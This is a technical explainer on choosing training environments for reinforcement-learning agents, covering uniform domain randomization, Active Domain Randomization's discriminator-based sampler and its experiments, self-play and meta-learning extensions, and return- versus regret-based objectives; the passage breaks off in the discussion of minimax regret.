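# Learning to sample the training environments an agent finds hardest

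## Training an agent across many simulated environments

Robots, drones and game-playing programs often learn by practising in a simulator. The people who train them usually change the simulator between attempts, for example by making the floor more slippery, weakening a motor or moving a wall. The standard method is to choose these changes at random, which works better than one might expect. Researchers have also built procedures that estimate which conditions are currently difficult for the learner and pick those more often.

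### Learning by trial and error in an adjustable simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a program on the consequences of its own actions. At each time step the program receives the current state (for a robot arm, its joint angles and the position of the object it should move). It picks an action, such as a new target angle for each joint, and gets back a new state and a number, the reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The agent is that policy while it trains. A run from a starting state to an end point or a time limit is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

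return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A typical training algorithm runs some episodes, compares their returns with a prediction, and adjusts the network to make actions that led to better results than predicted more likely.

The agent starts without a dataset. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that it generates its own training data by acting, so it learns only from the situations it meets. The choice of where it practises therefore strongly affects what it learns.

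A simulator has adjustable settings, such as friction, motor strength, the mass of a limb, or the position of each wall in a maze. These are its environment parameters, and an environment is one complete assignment of values to them (many papers say "level" or "task" instead). *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) formalizes this by calling a simulator with free parameters θ "underspecified". Each value of θ turns the simulator into a separate decision problem with its own rules for how one state follows another, so the best policy can differ from one environment to the next. For example, a push that moves a puck to its target under high friction can send it too far when friction is lower.

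The agent usually does not observe θ. It has to either learn behaviour that works whatever θ is, or infer aspects of θ, such as whether the puck is slippery, from the last few moments.

### From the simulator to the robot

Practice on real hardware is slow, and an agent that tries random actions can damage itself or whatever is nearby. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to push a puck using about 100 million simulated steps, which took about eight hours on a 100-core cluster. At one action every 0.04 seconds, the arm's control rate, the same practice on a real arm would have taken more than 1,100 continuous hours. This makes it appealing to train entirely in simulation and then run the finished policy on the robot with no further learning, which is called zero-shot transfer.

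A policy trained in a single simulated environment tends to perform worse on the real system. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists ways in which simulators differ from the world. They treat flexible parts as rigid, reduce contact between surfaces to a few points, and rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. Training makes these errors more harmful because it pushes the policy towards whatever earns return in the simulator, and exploiting a flaw in the contact model can earn as much return as a sound grip. The survey distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real systems, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in each. Only the performance gap has to be small, so an engineer can either make the simulator more accurate or make the policy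 less sensitive to the inaccuracy that remains.

Domain randomization does the latter. In its best-known early statement, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues varied the simulator so widely that the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". They randomized textures, lights, camera position and the number of distracting objects on a table, with no attempt at realism, and the network then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. The network was an object detector trained on labelled images, not an agent trained by reward. Researchers almost immediately extended the idea to physics. *Visual* randomization now refers to changes in appearance and *dynamics* randomization to changes in quantities such as mass and friction, a division that *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) also uses.

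The usual form is uniform domain randomization. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, write it as a short loop:

1. Before training, set a lower and an upper bound for each environment parameter.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for each parameter independently and uniformly between its bounds.
3. Build the environment with those values and run the current policy in it.
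4. Update the policy on the recorded states, actions and rewards, then go back to step 2.

The reward function and γ stay the same throughout. The loop maximizes the agent's average return over the box of parameter values. This average can be high even if the agent performs badly in some corner of the box, which is a major reason to look for a better way to sample environments.

Peng and colleagues used the plain method to train a robot arm, randomizing 95 parameters. A network without memory that trained in one fixed environment never succeeded on the real robot in 10 trials. The same network trained with randomization succeeded in about two thirds of 12 trials, and a network with memory, which can infer the physics from what has just happened, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. Even with so few trials, the jump from zero to two thirds is unlikely to be luck, but the further gain from memory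 is less certain.

In that experiment, the success rate of the network with memory fell from 89% to 29% when Peng and colleagues stopped randomizing the time between actions, but only to 64% when they instead fixed the masses of the arm's links. The choice of which parameters to vary can therefore matter more than how they are sampled. The researchers also drew masses, damping, friction and controller gains on a logarithmic scale. Even uniform sampling requires a choice of scale, which affects which environments the agent sees most. The puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5, and a uniform draw over that range is above 1 about 82% of the time, compared with 41% for a logarithmic draw.

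Randomization has since contributed to robot hands that manipulate objects, four-legged walking robots and champion-level drone racing, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites theoretical work that bounds the gap between simulation and reality under uniform randomization and proves that, for linear systems, the method is asymptotically as sample-efficient as possible.

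Training on a range of simulators that includes the real system does not guarantee good performance on it. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained agents to control a pendulum of unknown mass and length, using a second simulator in place of the real pendulum. Training on values drawn uniformly from a wide range that included the true ones gave an average return of −749 (closer to zero is better), about the same as the −771 from training on a wrong guess. Estimating the mass and length from 50 measurement runs and training only on that estimate gave −337. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that one policy for the whole range ends up mediocre on any particular pendulum, though they acknowledge that the widest ranges may simply have needed longer training.

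The experiment favours measurement, since the simulator could reproduce the "real" pendulum exactly with the right two parameter values. A real robot has friction and delays that no simulator settings match. Still, the result supports measuring what one can before building any sampler, because a range too wide for one policy to handle well remains too wide when a more sophisticated sampler draws from it.

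### What uniform draws can waste

Mehta and colleagues ask whether all the environments that uniform randomization produces are equally useful for training. Useful ones could be rare when many parameters vary. Suppose the agent still has something to learn in only a tenth of each parameter's range. With two parameters, 1% of uniform draws fall within that tenth for both, but with eight parameters, only one draw in a hundred million does so for all of them.

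In one of their experiments, an agent trained for a million steps on a simulated arm with eight randomized parameters, in episodes of at most 100 steps. That is 10,000 episodes if they all run to full length. If one draw in a hundred million is informative, the chance that training would include even one informative draw is about one in ten thousand.

This arithmetic makes the strong assumption that an agent learns from an environment only when all eight parameters fall in their informative tenths at once. If any one of them is enough, 57% of uniform draws are informative and uniform sampling needs little improvement. Peng and colleagues trained a working policy for a robot arm with independent random draws over 95 parameters, which would have been impossible if useful practice had required all 95 to fall in their informative ranges together. Mehta and colleagues' puck-pushing task is a milder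 case, with two parameters, friction and damping. The hardest environments are those in which the puck keeps sliding after contact. These make up about a quarter of the training region, so a uniform sampler draws one about every fourth episode.

Conjunctions do bite when the parameters describe a layout. A wall in a maze is a row of blocks that happen to stand next to one another, and as Dennis and colleagues observe, blocks in random positions seldom form one. An agent that trains on scattered blocks may never have to find its way round a long barrier. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) reports a measured case, in which each training problem pairs a room layout with a task to carry out there. Drawing the two independently gave solvable problems only about 3–4% of the time. Drawing the task to suit the layout raised the share to around 85%. (Nothing in that remedy involves estimating difficulty.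 Sometimes the cheapest cure for wasted draws is a better random generator.)

Uniform sampling also wastes more episodes as training goes on, because it keeps drawing environments the agent has already mastered as often as it did at the start. If the agent can easily handle nine tenths of the range, nine episodes in ten go to practice it hardly needs. Removing all of that practice would create a new problem, though, because some of it guards against forgetting.

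### Samplers, agents and four meanings of "hardest"

The alternative is to choose environments based on how the agent is doing. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes this in terms that much of the field has kept. A teacher picks a task, a student trains on it and returns a score, and the teacher uses the score to pick the next task, learning about the student during the same training run. The student is the agent, and the teacher is a sampler, the procedure that chooses the agent's training environments. Some papers call the sampler an adversary because they reward it when the agent does badly. Uniform domain randomization is also a sampler, but it doesn't use the scores.

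The environments that a sampler produces over time form a curriculum. The term used to mean a list of tasks in order of difficulty that a person wrote by hand, with a rule for when to move on. It now covers any sequence or changing distribution of training environments. Dennis and colleagues named the automatic version unsupervised environment design. In this version, a developer supplies only the free parameters and an algorithm produces the distribution. Work under that name mostly treats the choice of environments as a game between the sampler and the agent.

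All this leaves open what a sampler should look for. "Train on what the agent finds hardest" sounds like an instruction, but it has at least four meanings in this literature:

- **Lowest return.** The hardest environment is the one where the agent currently collects the least reward. Dennis and colleagues note that a sampler with this aim has every incentive to build mazes whose goal no agent could reach.
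- **Largest regret.** Regret is the best achievable expected return in an environment minus the agent's expected return there. An impossible maze has zero regret, because nobody could have done better. The catch is that the best achievable return is seldom known.
- **Fastest change in performance.** This is learning progress, and it favours environments where the agent's scores have recently moved. Matiisen and colleagues use the size of the change and disregard its sign, so that a task the agent is forgetting also gets attention.
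- **Least consistent success.** If the agent succeeds in an environment with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is zero at certain failure and at certain success and largest at p = 0.5. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, read it as a measure of how inconsistent the agent's performance is.

These can disagree completely. Take four invented mazes in which success is worth a return of 1 and failure 0, with no discounting:

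| Maze | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Best achievable | Regret | Change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and winding | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| One confusing fork | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Newly half-learned | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

A sampler that looks for low return picks the walled-off maze, one that looks for regret picks the winding maze, one that looks for learning progress picks the half-learned maze, and one that looks for learnability picks the fork. Only the first choice is clearly a mistake. The winding maze has the most room for improvement, but an agent that succeeds there one time in twenty may get too little reward to learn from. The agent has recently been improving in the half-learned maze, but it may have little left to learn there. Active Domain Randomization rewards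 a sampler for environments in which a discriminator can tell the agent's behaviour from its behaviour at the simulator's default settings, rather than using any of these four measures directly.

Before each episode or batch of episodes, the training procedure has to choose which environment would be best for the agent at its current level, given a limited number of simulator steps. Each choice soon goes out of date, because training on an environment changes the score that selected it. Estimating these scores also uses simulator steps. Ten test episodes in a maze with a true success rate of 0.5 give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.16, and those episodes may add nothing to the agent's training. Uniform sampling needs no such estimates. Matiisen and colleagues found it "surprisingly efficient" on one of their tasks, although their own samplers generally did better.

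## Rewarding the sampler with a discriminator: Active Domain Randomization

Active Domain Randomization chooses environments using a discriminator instead of estimated success rates. The discriminator is a separate neural network that learns to tell the agent's experience in a proposed environment from its experience in the reference environment, the simulator at its default settings. Mehta and colleagues, who developed the method, expected the environments easiest to tell apart from the reference to be the ones the agent currently struggles with.

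Papers often abbreviate Active Domain Randomization and two other methods as ADR. *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2018) trains image recognizers and rewards its sampler for images on which they make large errors. Automatic domain randomization, from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), gradually widens the range of each parameter. Readers who see ADR in a table of results need the citation to tell which method it is. In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025), for example, it is OpenAI's.

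### One round of training

The sampler is a small group of neural networks, which Mehta and colleagues call particles. They used 10 for a landing task and 15 for tasks with robot arms. Each environment parameter is put on a scale from 0 to 1, and training then repeats five steps:

1. Each particle changes its current parameter values by a small amount, at most 0.05 per parameter, and the simulator builds an environment from the result.
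2. The agent runs an episode in each proposed environment and, with the same policy, an episode in the reference environment.
3. The discriminator scores the episode from each proposed environment, and the score becomes the reward of the particle that made the proposal.
4. The agent updates its policy on the episodes from the proposed environments, using the ordinary reward of the task. It does not train on the reference episodes.
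5. The particles update on their rewards, and the discriminator updates on both sets of episodes.

The sampler is also a reinforcement learner. Its state is a setting of the parameters, and its action is a change to that setting. A particle needs at least 20 moves to cross the full range of a parameter, and after every 50 moves it restarts at a uniformly random point.

The reference episodes have to come from the current policy. If they came from an older policy, the discriminator could separate the two sets by how skilled the agent was, and its score would no longer depend only on the environment. The agent's learning algorithm matters less, because the sampler needs only the episodes. Mehta and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, but the sampler works with other algorithms after minor changes.

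### The reward

The discriminator takes in one step of an episode at a time, as a triple of state, action and next state. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the triple came from a proposed environment and not from the reference. The sampler's reward for an environment Eᵢ is

rᵢ = log D(y | τᵢ ~ π(·; Eᵢ))

Here τᵢ is the episode that policy π produced in Eᵢ, D is the discriminator's output, and y is the label "proposed environment". The reward is never above zero. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two sources, D is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. The reward rises to −0.11 at D = 0.9 and falls to −2.30 at D = 0.1.

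An episode has many triples, so an implementer has to decide how to combine their scores. The formula takes a logarithm, while the implementation notes of Mehta and colleagues describe using the discriminator's average output over the episode as the reward. The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. If half the triples in an episode score 0.99 and half score 0.01, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −2.31. Averaging the logarithms heavily penalizes an environment in which part of the episode, such as the first seconds of a descent, looks just like the reference.

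The researchers also stress computing the reward before the discriminator trains on the same episodes. Otherwise, the discriminator could partly memorize the new triples, and a high score might reflect that memorization rather than a general difference between the environments.

### Attraction and repulsion between particles

A single particle that maximized this reward might settle in one corner of the parameter range, and the agent would then practise on very little else. To prevent this, Mehta and colleagues train the particles together with Stein variational policy gradient, a 2017 method for learning a varied group of policies. The update for particle i is

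φᵢ ← φᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇J(φⱼ) + α ∇k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ]

The symbol φᵢ stands for the weights of particle i's network, N for the number of particles and ε for the step size. J(φⱼ) is the total discriminator reward that particle j can expect. Both gradients are with respect to φⱼ. The kernel k measures how similar two particles are:

k(φⱼ, φᵢ) = exp(−‖φⱼ − φᵢ‖² / h)

It equals 1 for identical particles and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width h depends on the median distance between particles.

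The first term in the brackets attracts particles to high reward. Each particle follows its own gradient and also those of the others, in proportion to their similarity, so what one particle learns helps its neighbours. The second term repels. Differentiating the kernel gives

∇k(φⱼ, φᵢ) = (2/h)(φᵢ − φⱼ) k(φⱼ, φᵢ)

which points from particle j towards particle i and therefore pushes i away. The temperature α sets the strength of this push, and the researchers used α = 10. With only one particle the second term is zero and the update becomes ordinary gradient ascent.

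The repulsion acts on network weights, though, and two networks with very different weights can propose the same friction. The random restarts and the randomness in each particle's moves also spread the proposals. Mehta and colleagues did not test the kernel separately, so someone building a simpler version could reasonably start with independent particles and restarts, and add the kernel only if the proposals bunch up.

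### Why a different environment need not be a harder one

The sampler's reward does not include the task reward. A high score means that the agent's experience in an environment is recognizably different from its experience in the reference, which can also happen when the environment is easier. A lander with an unusually powerful engine, for example, may brake later and follow a path that never occurs at the default strength. The discriminator can distinguish that path from the reference paths even if every landing is perfect.

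The score also mixes two kinds of difference. Take one proposed environment and the reference, with equal numbers of triples from each. Let q(s, a, s′) be how often a triple occurs in the proposed environment and p(s, a, s′) how often it occurs in the reference. The best possible discriminator outputs q/(q + p), which depends only on the ratio q/p. The logarithm of that ratio splits into two parts:

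log [q(s, a, s′) / p(s, a, s′)] = log [q(s, a) / p(s, a)] + log [q(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a)]

The first part concerns behaviour, meaning the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes there. The second concerns physics, meaning what follows a given action in a given state. Mehta and colleagues argue that as the agent improves in a difficult environment, its experience there becomes harder to distinguish from experience in the reference environment, so the sampler moves on to other environments. But improvement can reduce only the behavioural difference. An engine of strength 20 accelerates the craft more than one of strength 13 however well the agent flies, and a discriminator that sees the state before and after each action has enough information to detect the difference.

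Even the behavioural part can grow as the agent becomes more skilled. An agent that has learned to handle a slippery puck pushes it more gently than it pushes a rough one, so its actions differ more between the two environments than those of a novice that hits both pucks equally hard.

In practice the discriminator is far from optimal. It is a small network with two layers of 128 units, trained while the agent keeps changing. It may miss a slight change in acceleration but still detect a crash, because a crash leads to states that seldom occur in the reference environment. In that case the score would roughly track failure, as intended. Recording the agent's return alongside the discriminator's score for each proposed environment would test this. If environments with high scores also have high returns, the sampler is choosing environments that are different but not hard for the agent.

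Later papers often blur the distinction between discrepancy and difficulty. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes the method as using the "performance difference" between the two environments, which the reward does not measure. Niu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *DR2L*, restate the intuition that a larger discrepancy means a harder sample, though they based their own driving system on automatic domain randomization. Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, qualify this intuition by describing the reference environment as "generally easier". Environments that differ from the reference tend to be harder if it is close to the easiest in the range, but many of them are easier if it lies in the middle.

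*Adversarial Domain Randomization*, an image-recognition method with the same initials, avoids the problem by rewarding the sampler with the learner's loss, which measures error directly. Trained this way, the sampler often produced cut-off or partly hidden objects and easily confused classes. Mehta and colleagues say they learn a substitute signal because reinforcement learning has no such supervisory loss. But it does have a return, which the agent already collects in every episode. Return is an imperfect measure of difficulty because the best achievable return varies between environments, but the discriminator's score does not correct for that either.

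The position of the reference differs between the simulated tasks that Mehta and colleagues used:

| Task | What varies | Training range | Reference | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | main engine strength | 8 to 20 | 13 | 8 to 11 |
| Pusher | puck friction and damping | 0.67 to 1 × default | 1 × default | 0.5 to 0.67 × default |
| ErgoReacher | damping of each of four joints | 0.3 to 2 × default | 1 × default | 0.2 × default |
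| ErgoReacher | maximum torque of each of four joints | 1 to 4 × default | 1 × default | 1 × default |

### The lunar lander

In LunarLander the agent has to set a spacecraft down gently in a marked zone, and its reward depends on such things as fuel use and impact speed. Mehta and colleagues varied only the strength of the main engine. They found by trial that weaker engines make the task harder, and that below 7.5 it becomes impossible. (An earlier attempt with a range of 6 to 20 ended in useless agents.)

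The researchers compared four agents. The first trained only at the default strength of 13, the second on strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 20, and the third with Active Domain Randomization over that same range. The fourth, the "oracle", trained on strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 11, a range the researchers picked by hand because they knew it was hard. Each point on their curves averages 25 trials, with five random starts for each of five training runs. Five independently trained agents are few for judging a method whose main claimed benefit is consistency.

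All the agents solved the task at engine strengths above 12, so the methods differed only on weaker engines. There the default and uniform agents failed, while Active Domain Randomization came close to the oracle. Uniform sampling took a quarter of its draws from strengths between 8 and 11. The oracle took all of its draws from that range and still solved the task with the strong engines it had not trained on. This result doesn't involve a discriminator, and it supports the basic premise that agents learn more from some environments than from others.

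The sampler's choices during training are more informative about the discriminator. The sampler drew engine strengths roughly uniformly for the first 650,000 of one million steps, then concentrated on strong engines until step 800,000. By then the agent could land with all the strong engines, and the sampler turned to weak ones for the rest of training.

Mehta and colleagues interpret this as the sampler finding one weakness after another. The first move fits their interpretation, because the agent still had trouble with strong engines at that stage. It fits equally well with a sampler that simply prefers environments unlike the default, because strength 20 is 7 units from the default and strength 8 is only 5. The later move is better evidence for their interpretation. Strong engines were as physically different from the default after 800,000 steps as before, so a discriminator that responded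 mainly to physics should have kept rewarding them. Instead, the sampler's choices changed along with the agent's behaviour. But with a single parameter, the range has only two ends, and the sampler could also have moved from one to the other by random drift.

The long uniform phase may simply reflect how few episodes the particles have had to learn from. LunarLander episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so 650,000 steps could be as few as 650 episodes, or 65 for each of the 10 particles, though crashes and early landings would raise the number. The particles start from uniform random points, so they sample more or less uniformly until they have learned something. A short training run could therefore end before the sampler has had any effect.

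The researchers also reused a trained sampler with a new agent. They kept the particles and the discriminator from a finished LunarLander run, replaced the agent with a randomly initialized network and trained again. The new agent handled the range of engine strengths even better than one trained alongside a new sampler, although it learned more slowly at the default strength. Reuse would be convenient for anyone who trains many agents on one task. Mehta and colleagues contrast the reused sampler with an adversary trained to push the agent off course, which would overpower an untrained agent.

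The result also weakens the case for adapting to each agent. A sampler that had come to prefer weak engines by the end of its first run worked well for training an agent that could not yet land at all, and so did the oracle, which never adapted. On this task, a fixed preference for weak engines may provide most of the benefit.

### Pushing and reaching

A person can find the hard range of a single parameter by hand. Mehta and colleagues expected a learned sampler to help more as the number of parameters grows, and tested this on two simulated robot arms.

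The first, Pusher, is the puck-pushing task with two parameters. It is hardest when low friction and damping let the puck slide. The researchers trained on values between 0.67 and 1 times the default and tested on slipperier pucks, with values down to half the default. Active Domain Randomization left the puck closer to the target than uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions, and its results varied less between runs. On the hardest test, the uniform agent learned to do fairly well early in training and then lost the ability. The Active Domain Randomization agent also had temporary setbacks but recovered.

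Here the reference environment lies in the easiest corner of the training range, so every departure from it makes the puck more slippery. Difference from the reference therefore coincides almost completely with difficulty, and a discriminator that measured only difference would still have led the sampler to hard environments. The test region also begins where the slippery end of the training range stops. A fixed distribution tilted towards slippery pucks, with no discriminator or particles, might have done as well, but the researchers did not try one.

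In ErgoReacher, an arm with four joints has to touch a goal with its tip. Each joint has two parameters that vary, for eight in total. One is the joint's maximum torque, and the other is called gain in the paper's text and damping in its list of ranges. In the hard test, both are so low that gravity can pull the arm down into positions it is too weak to lift itself out of. Uniform sampling gave widely varying results on this test, and Active Domain Randomization gave better and steadier ones.

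The training ranges make this success harder to explain. Torques ran from the default up to four times the default, so the reference environment had the weakest motors in training. Any torque that differed from the reference was stronger and, by the researchers' account, easier. The hard test used the default torque, so a sampler that favoured torques unlike the reference would have moved away from the test conditions. Perhaps the second parameter mattered more, or the discriminator responded mainly to an arm that had collapsed. Knowing which environments the sampler chose would help to settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues did not report this for ErgoReacher. The result is therefore evidence that the method can work with eight parameters, but not that it works by finding the hardest environments.

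### Tests on real robots

Mehta and colleagues then moved the finished policies to an inexpensive real arm, the Poppy Ergo Jr., with no further training. They tested five policies per method on two tasks, reaching and pushing. They varied motor strength for reaching and how slippery the puck was for pushing. Each policy attempted 25 random goals, for 125 trials per method in each setting.

Active Domain Randomization performed better than uniform sampling in some settings and about the same in others, with less spread throughout. The smaller spread matters in practice because someone who deploys a robot usually has one policy and wants to know that it isn't a poor one. Still, the 125 trials come from five policies, and we learn little about how the next training run would turn out by testing the same policy repeatedly. A single poor uniform policy would account for a fifth of all the trials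 and could produce most of the extra spread.

These tests are still the strongest part of the evidence in one respect, because no simulator setting reproduces the real arm exactly. The sampler therefore could not have prepared the agent for them by happening to favour the right part of a parameter range.

### The cost of the reference episodes

Every method in these comparisons trained for one million steps, but for Active Domain Randomization, Mehta and colleagues counted only steps in the proposed environments. The algorithm also runs a reference episode for each episode in a proposed environment, so if the two last about equally long, it uses about two million simulator steps. The agents received equal amounts of training data, but an agent trained with uniform sampling could have trained for roughly twice as long using the same number of simulator steps.

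Whether longer training would have closed the gap probably depends on the task. In Pusher, the uniform agent got worse on the hard test as training continued, so a second million steps might not have helped. They might have helped on the lander, because two million steps of uniform sampling would draw as many weak engines as one million steps of sampling them twice as often.

Some of the extra computation seems avoidable. The reward formula uses only the episode from the proposed environment, so reference episodes are needed only to train the discriminator. A sampler with 15 particles could run two or three reference episodes per round and share them among all the particles. The discriminator would then need some reweighting, because its output depends on the proportion of triples from each source.

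A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers did not test a sampler that used the same particles but was rewarded for low return or for recent change in return. Apart from the oracle on the lander, they compared their method only with uniform sampling and, in some tests, with training at the default settings. The experiments therefore show that a non-uniform, changing distribution of environments can beat a uniform one, but not whether the discriminator improves on a simpler score.

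### Replacing the discriminator with a race

Raparthy and colleagues, a team that included several of the original researchers, kept the particles and dropped the discriminator. Their version uses self-play, in which two copies of a policy set and attempt tasks. By convention the copies have the names Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the reference environment until a separate stopping rule ends the attempt, and the state that Alice has reached becomes the goal. The particles then choose new environment parameters, and Bob tries to reach the same state in the changed environment. The particles and the stopping rule both receive the reward

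r = v · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob took and v is a scaling factor, set to 0.2. If Alice needs 20 steps and Bob needs 60, the reward is 8. If an easier environment lets Bob finish in 15, the reward is zero.

This reward measures how much longer the task takes in an environment than in the reference, so an environment that is different but easier gets no reward. That answers the main objection to the discriminator. The sampler also chooses goals and environments together, which makes sense for tasks where a nearby goal can be easy in any environment and a distant goal hard in all of them.

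The reward is still highest when Alice succeeds quickly and Bob cannot succeed. Raparthy and colleagues expect this to do little harm because Alice acts with an older copy of Bob's policy, so the goals should not be far beyond Bob's reach. That keeps the goals reasonable in the reference environment, but it does not guarantee that they can be reached in the changed environment. In one test, they deliberately included friction settings so low that the simulated physics became unstable. The sampler avoided these settings, while uniform sampling kept drawing them. This result is encouraging, but the reward formula does not guarantee that the sampler will avoid such settings.

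They trained four agents per method, for a million steps each, on the reaching task with eight parameters and a pushing task with one. On hard settings outside the training range, the combined method did better than both uniform sampling with a fixed goal and self-play goals trained only in the default environment. On the default settings, self-play goals alone already did much better than uniform sampling, so a good part of the improvement comes from the goals. They did not test self-play goals with uniformly drawn environments, so we can't tell whether the particles chose environments well or whether any variation in the environment would have helped.

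In simulated reaching, the new version of Active Domain Randomization varied less between training runs than the original. On the real pushing robot, it beat every method except the original. The researchers could not get into their laboratory to repeat the earlier tests, which had used lubricant to make the table slippery and paper around the object to make it rough, so they compared new measurements with old ones made under different conditions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which version is better on a real robot.

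### Choosing tasks for an agent that adapts

The second extension applies the discriminator to meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) uses a form of meta-learning that searches for initial network weights from which a single gradient step on a new task gives good performance. The agent therefore runs episodes in each task both before and after the step. The discriminator learns to tell the two sets of episodes apart, and the sampler earns more reward for tasks in which the episodes after the step are easy to recognize. Because the meta-learner produces both sets anyway, the method needs no extra reference episodes.

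The score also changes in meaning, because the discriminator rewards the sampler for how much a gradient step changes the agent's behaviour, whatever the direction. This is closer to learning progress than to difficulty. The researchers wanted the sampler to find tasks where the agent needs help, including those where the gradient step makes performance worse. But the discriminator also gives a high score to a task where one step turns a poor policy into an excellent one, and a low score to a plainly difficult task where the agent fails in the same way before and after the step.

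The clearest gain came on the simplest problem, in which a point has to move to a goal on a plane. Uniform sampling was very sensitive to the range of training goals. When each coordinate of the goal ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, the standard choice, all five training runs converged. Only two converged with a range of −1 to 1, and only one with −2 to 2. With the learned sampler, agents performed much better both inside and outside the training range.

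The gain mostly disappeared on more complex bodies. When a four-legged "ant" had to walk to a goal, the learned and uniform samplers gave about the same results. When it had to run at a target speed, the difference was insignificant for speeds up to 3, and the learned sampler's results were only slightly steadier for speeds up to 5. A humanoid that had to run in a given direction was somewhat more consistent with the learned sampler, but the gradient step still made it worse in many directions where it already did badly. In several of these experiments, the range of tasks mattered more than how the sampler chose within it, so if time is limited, it is probably better to try two or three ranges with uniform sampling before building a discriminator.

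### A later test of the discriminator's reward

In *A User's Guide to Calibrating Robotics Simulators*, Mehta, Handa and colleagues (2020) tested the method on a different problem, calibration, which means finding the parameter values at which a simulator reproduces recorded behaviour. They therefore reversed the sign of the reward, an idea from Mehta's master's thesis, so that the particles received the most reward for environments that the discriminator could not tell from the target. The benchmark covered nine simulated tasks with 2 to 51 unknown parameters, and used a different simulated environment in place of the real robot.

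The study compared the original design's discriminator with a much simpler score, the mean squared difference between the states the two environments reached from the same starting state under the same actions. Active Domain Randomization estimated the parameters better with this score than with the discriminator. The discriminator made results more variable, and fewer training runs converged. But SimOpt, a rival particle method, improved greatly with a discriminator, so the problem may be the combination of Active Domain Randomization with a learned reward, rather than learned rewards in general. Each experiment had only three runs.

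The repulsion between particles may have kept them from all settling on the same wrong answer when several parameter settings produced similar motion, but it also left individual particles scattered around the right answer. This scatter is a drawback in calibration, which has one correct answer, but it matters much less when the aim is to give an agent varied practice.

The simple score would be a poor replacement for the discriminator in the original method. If the actions are the same in both environments, any difference between the resulting states comes from the physics, so a sampler rewarded with that score would learn to choose the most unusual physics in the range, largely regardless of what the agent had learned. The discriminator can compare episodes in which the agent acts freely, so its score can fall as the agent stops crashing. To choose environments by difficulty without the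 discriminator's noise, a sampler needs a score based on how well the agent performs.

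## Scoring environments by low return or by regret

The simplest score based on performance is the agent's return, and the simplest rule is to train wherever that return is lowest. This rule needs neither a discriminator nor a reference environment. It works as long as the sampler can make the task harder but not impossible. Otherwise, the lowest returns come from environments that no agent could solve.

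### Training where the return is lowest

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this rule to forces instead of simulator settings. A second policy, the adversary, pushes on a simulated robot's body while the agent tries to walk or balance. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The agent trains for a while against a fixed adversary, the adversary trains against a fixed agent, and then the two repeat this cycle. Errors in a simulator's physics affect a robot much as unexpected forces do, so an agent that can handle the adversary's pushes should also cope better with a heavier body or a more slippery floor.

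The objective behind this is maximin. Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in environment θ. The maximin policy is the one with the best worst case:

choose π to maximize min over θ of V(π, θ)

Pure return minimization works only if the adversary's strength is limited. Dennis and colleagues showed this on a simulated one-legged hopper, whose adversary could add torque to each joint. They raised the limit on that torque from 10% to 100% of the agent's strength over 300 training iterations, then continued training. At full strength the adversary could make hopping impossible, and it kept the agent's reward at zero for the rest of the run. An agent can't learn when everything it does gets zero reward. A sampler that places walls in a maze is harder to limit, because a few blocks around the goal are enough to make it unreachable.

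Maximin can also choose badly when every player optimizes perfectly. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two environments. Policy A earns 0 in both environments, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects A because its worst return is 0 and B's is −1. The second environment decides the choice even though neither policy earns a positive return there, and the 100 that B earns in the first has no effect.

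### Minimax regret

Regret compares the agent with what was possible in the same environment. The minimax-regret policy keeps the largest shortfall as small as it can:

choose π to minimize max over θ of [ max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ) ]

In the example, policy A has a regret of 100 in the first environment, while B's largest regret is 1, so minimax regret selects B. Minimax regret can also lead to a different choice from uniform averaging. Suppose one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, and five others each earn 100 in four of them and 0 in the remaining one. Uniform averaging favours the five others, which average 80, but minimax regret selects the first policy, because its largest regret is 25 and theirs is 100.

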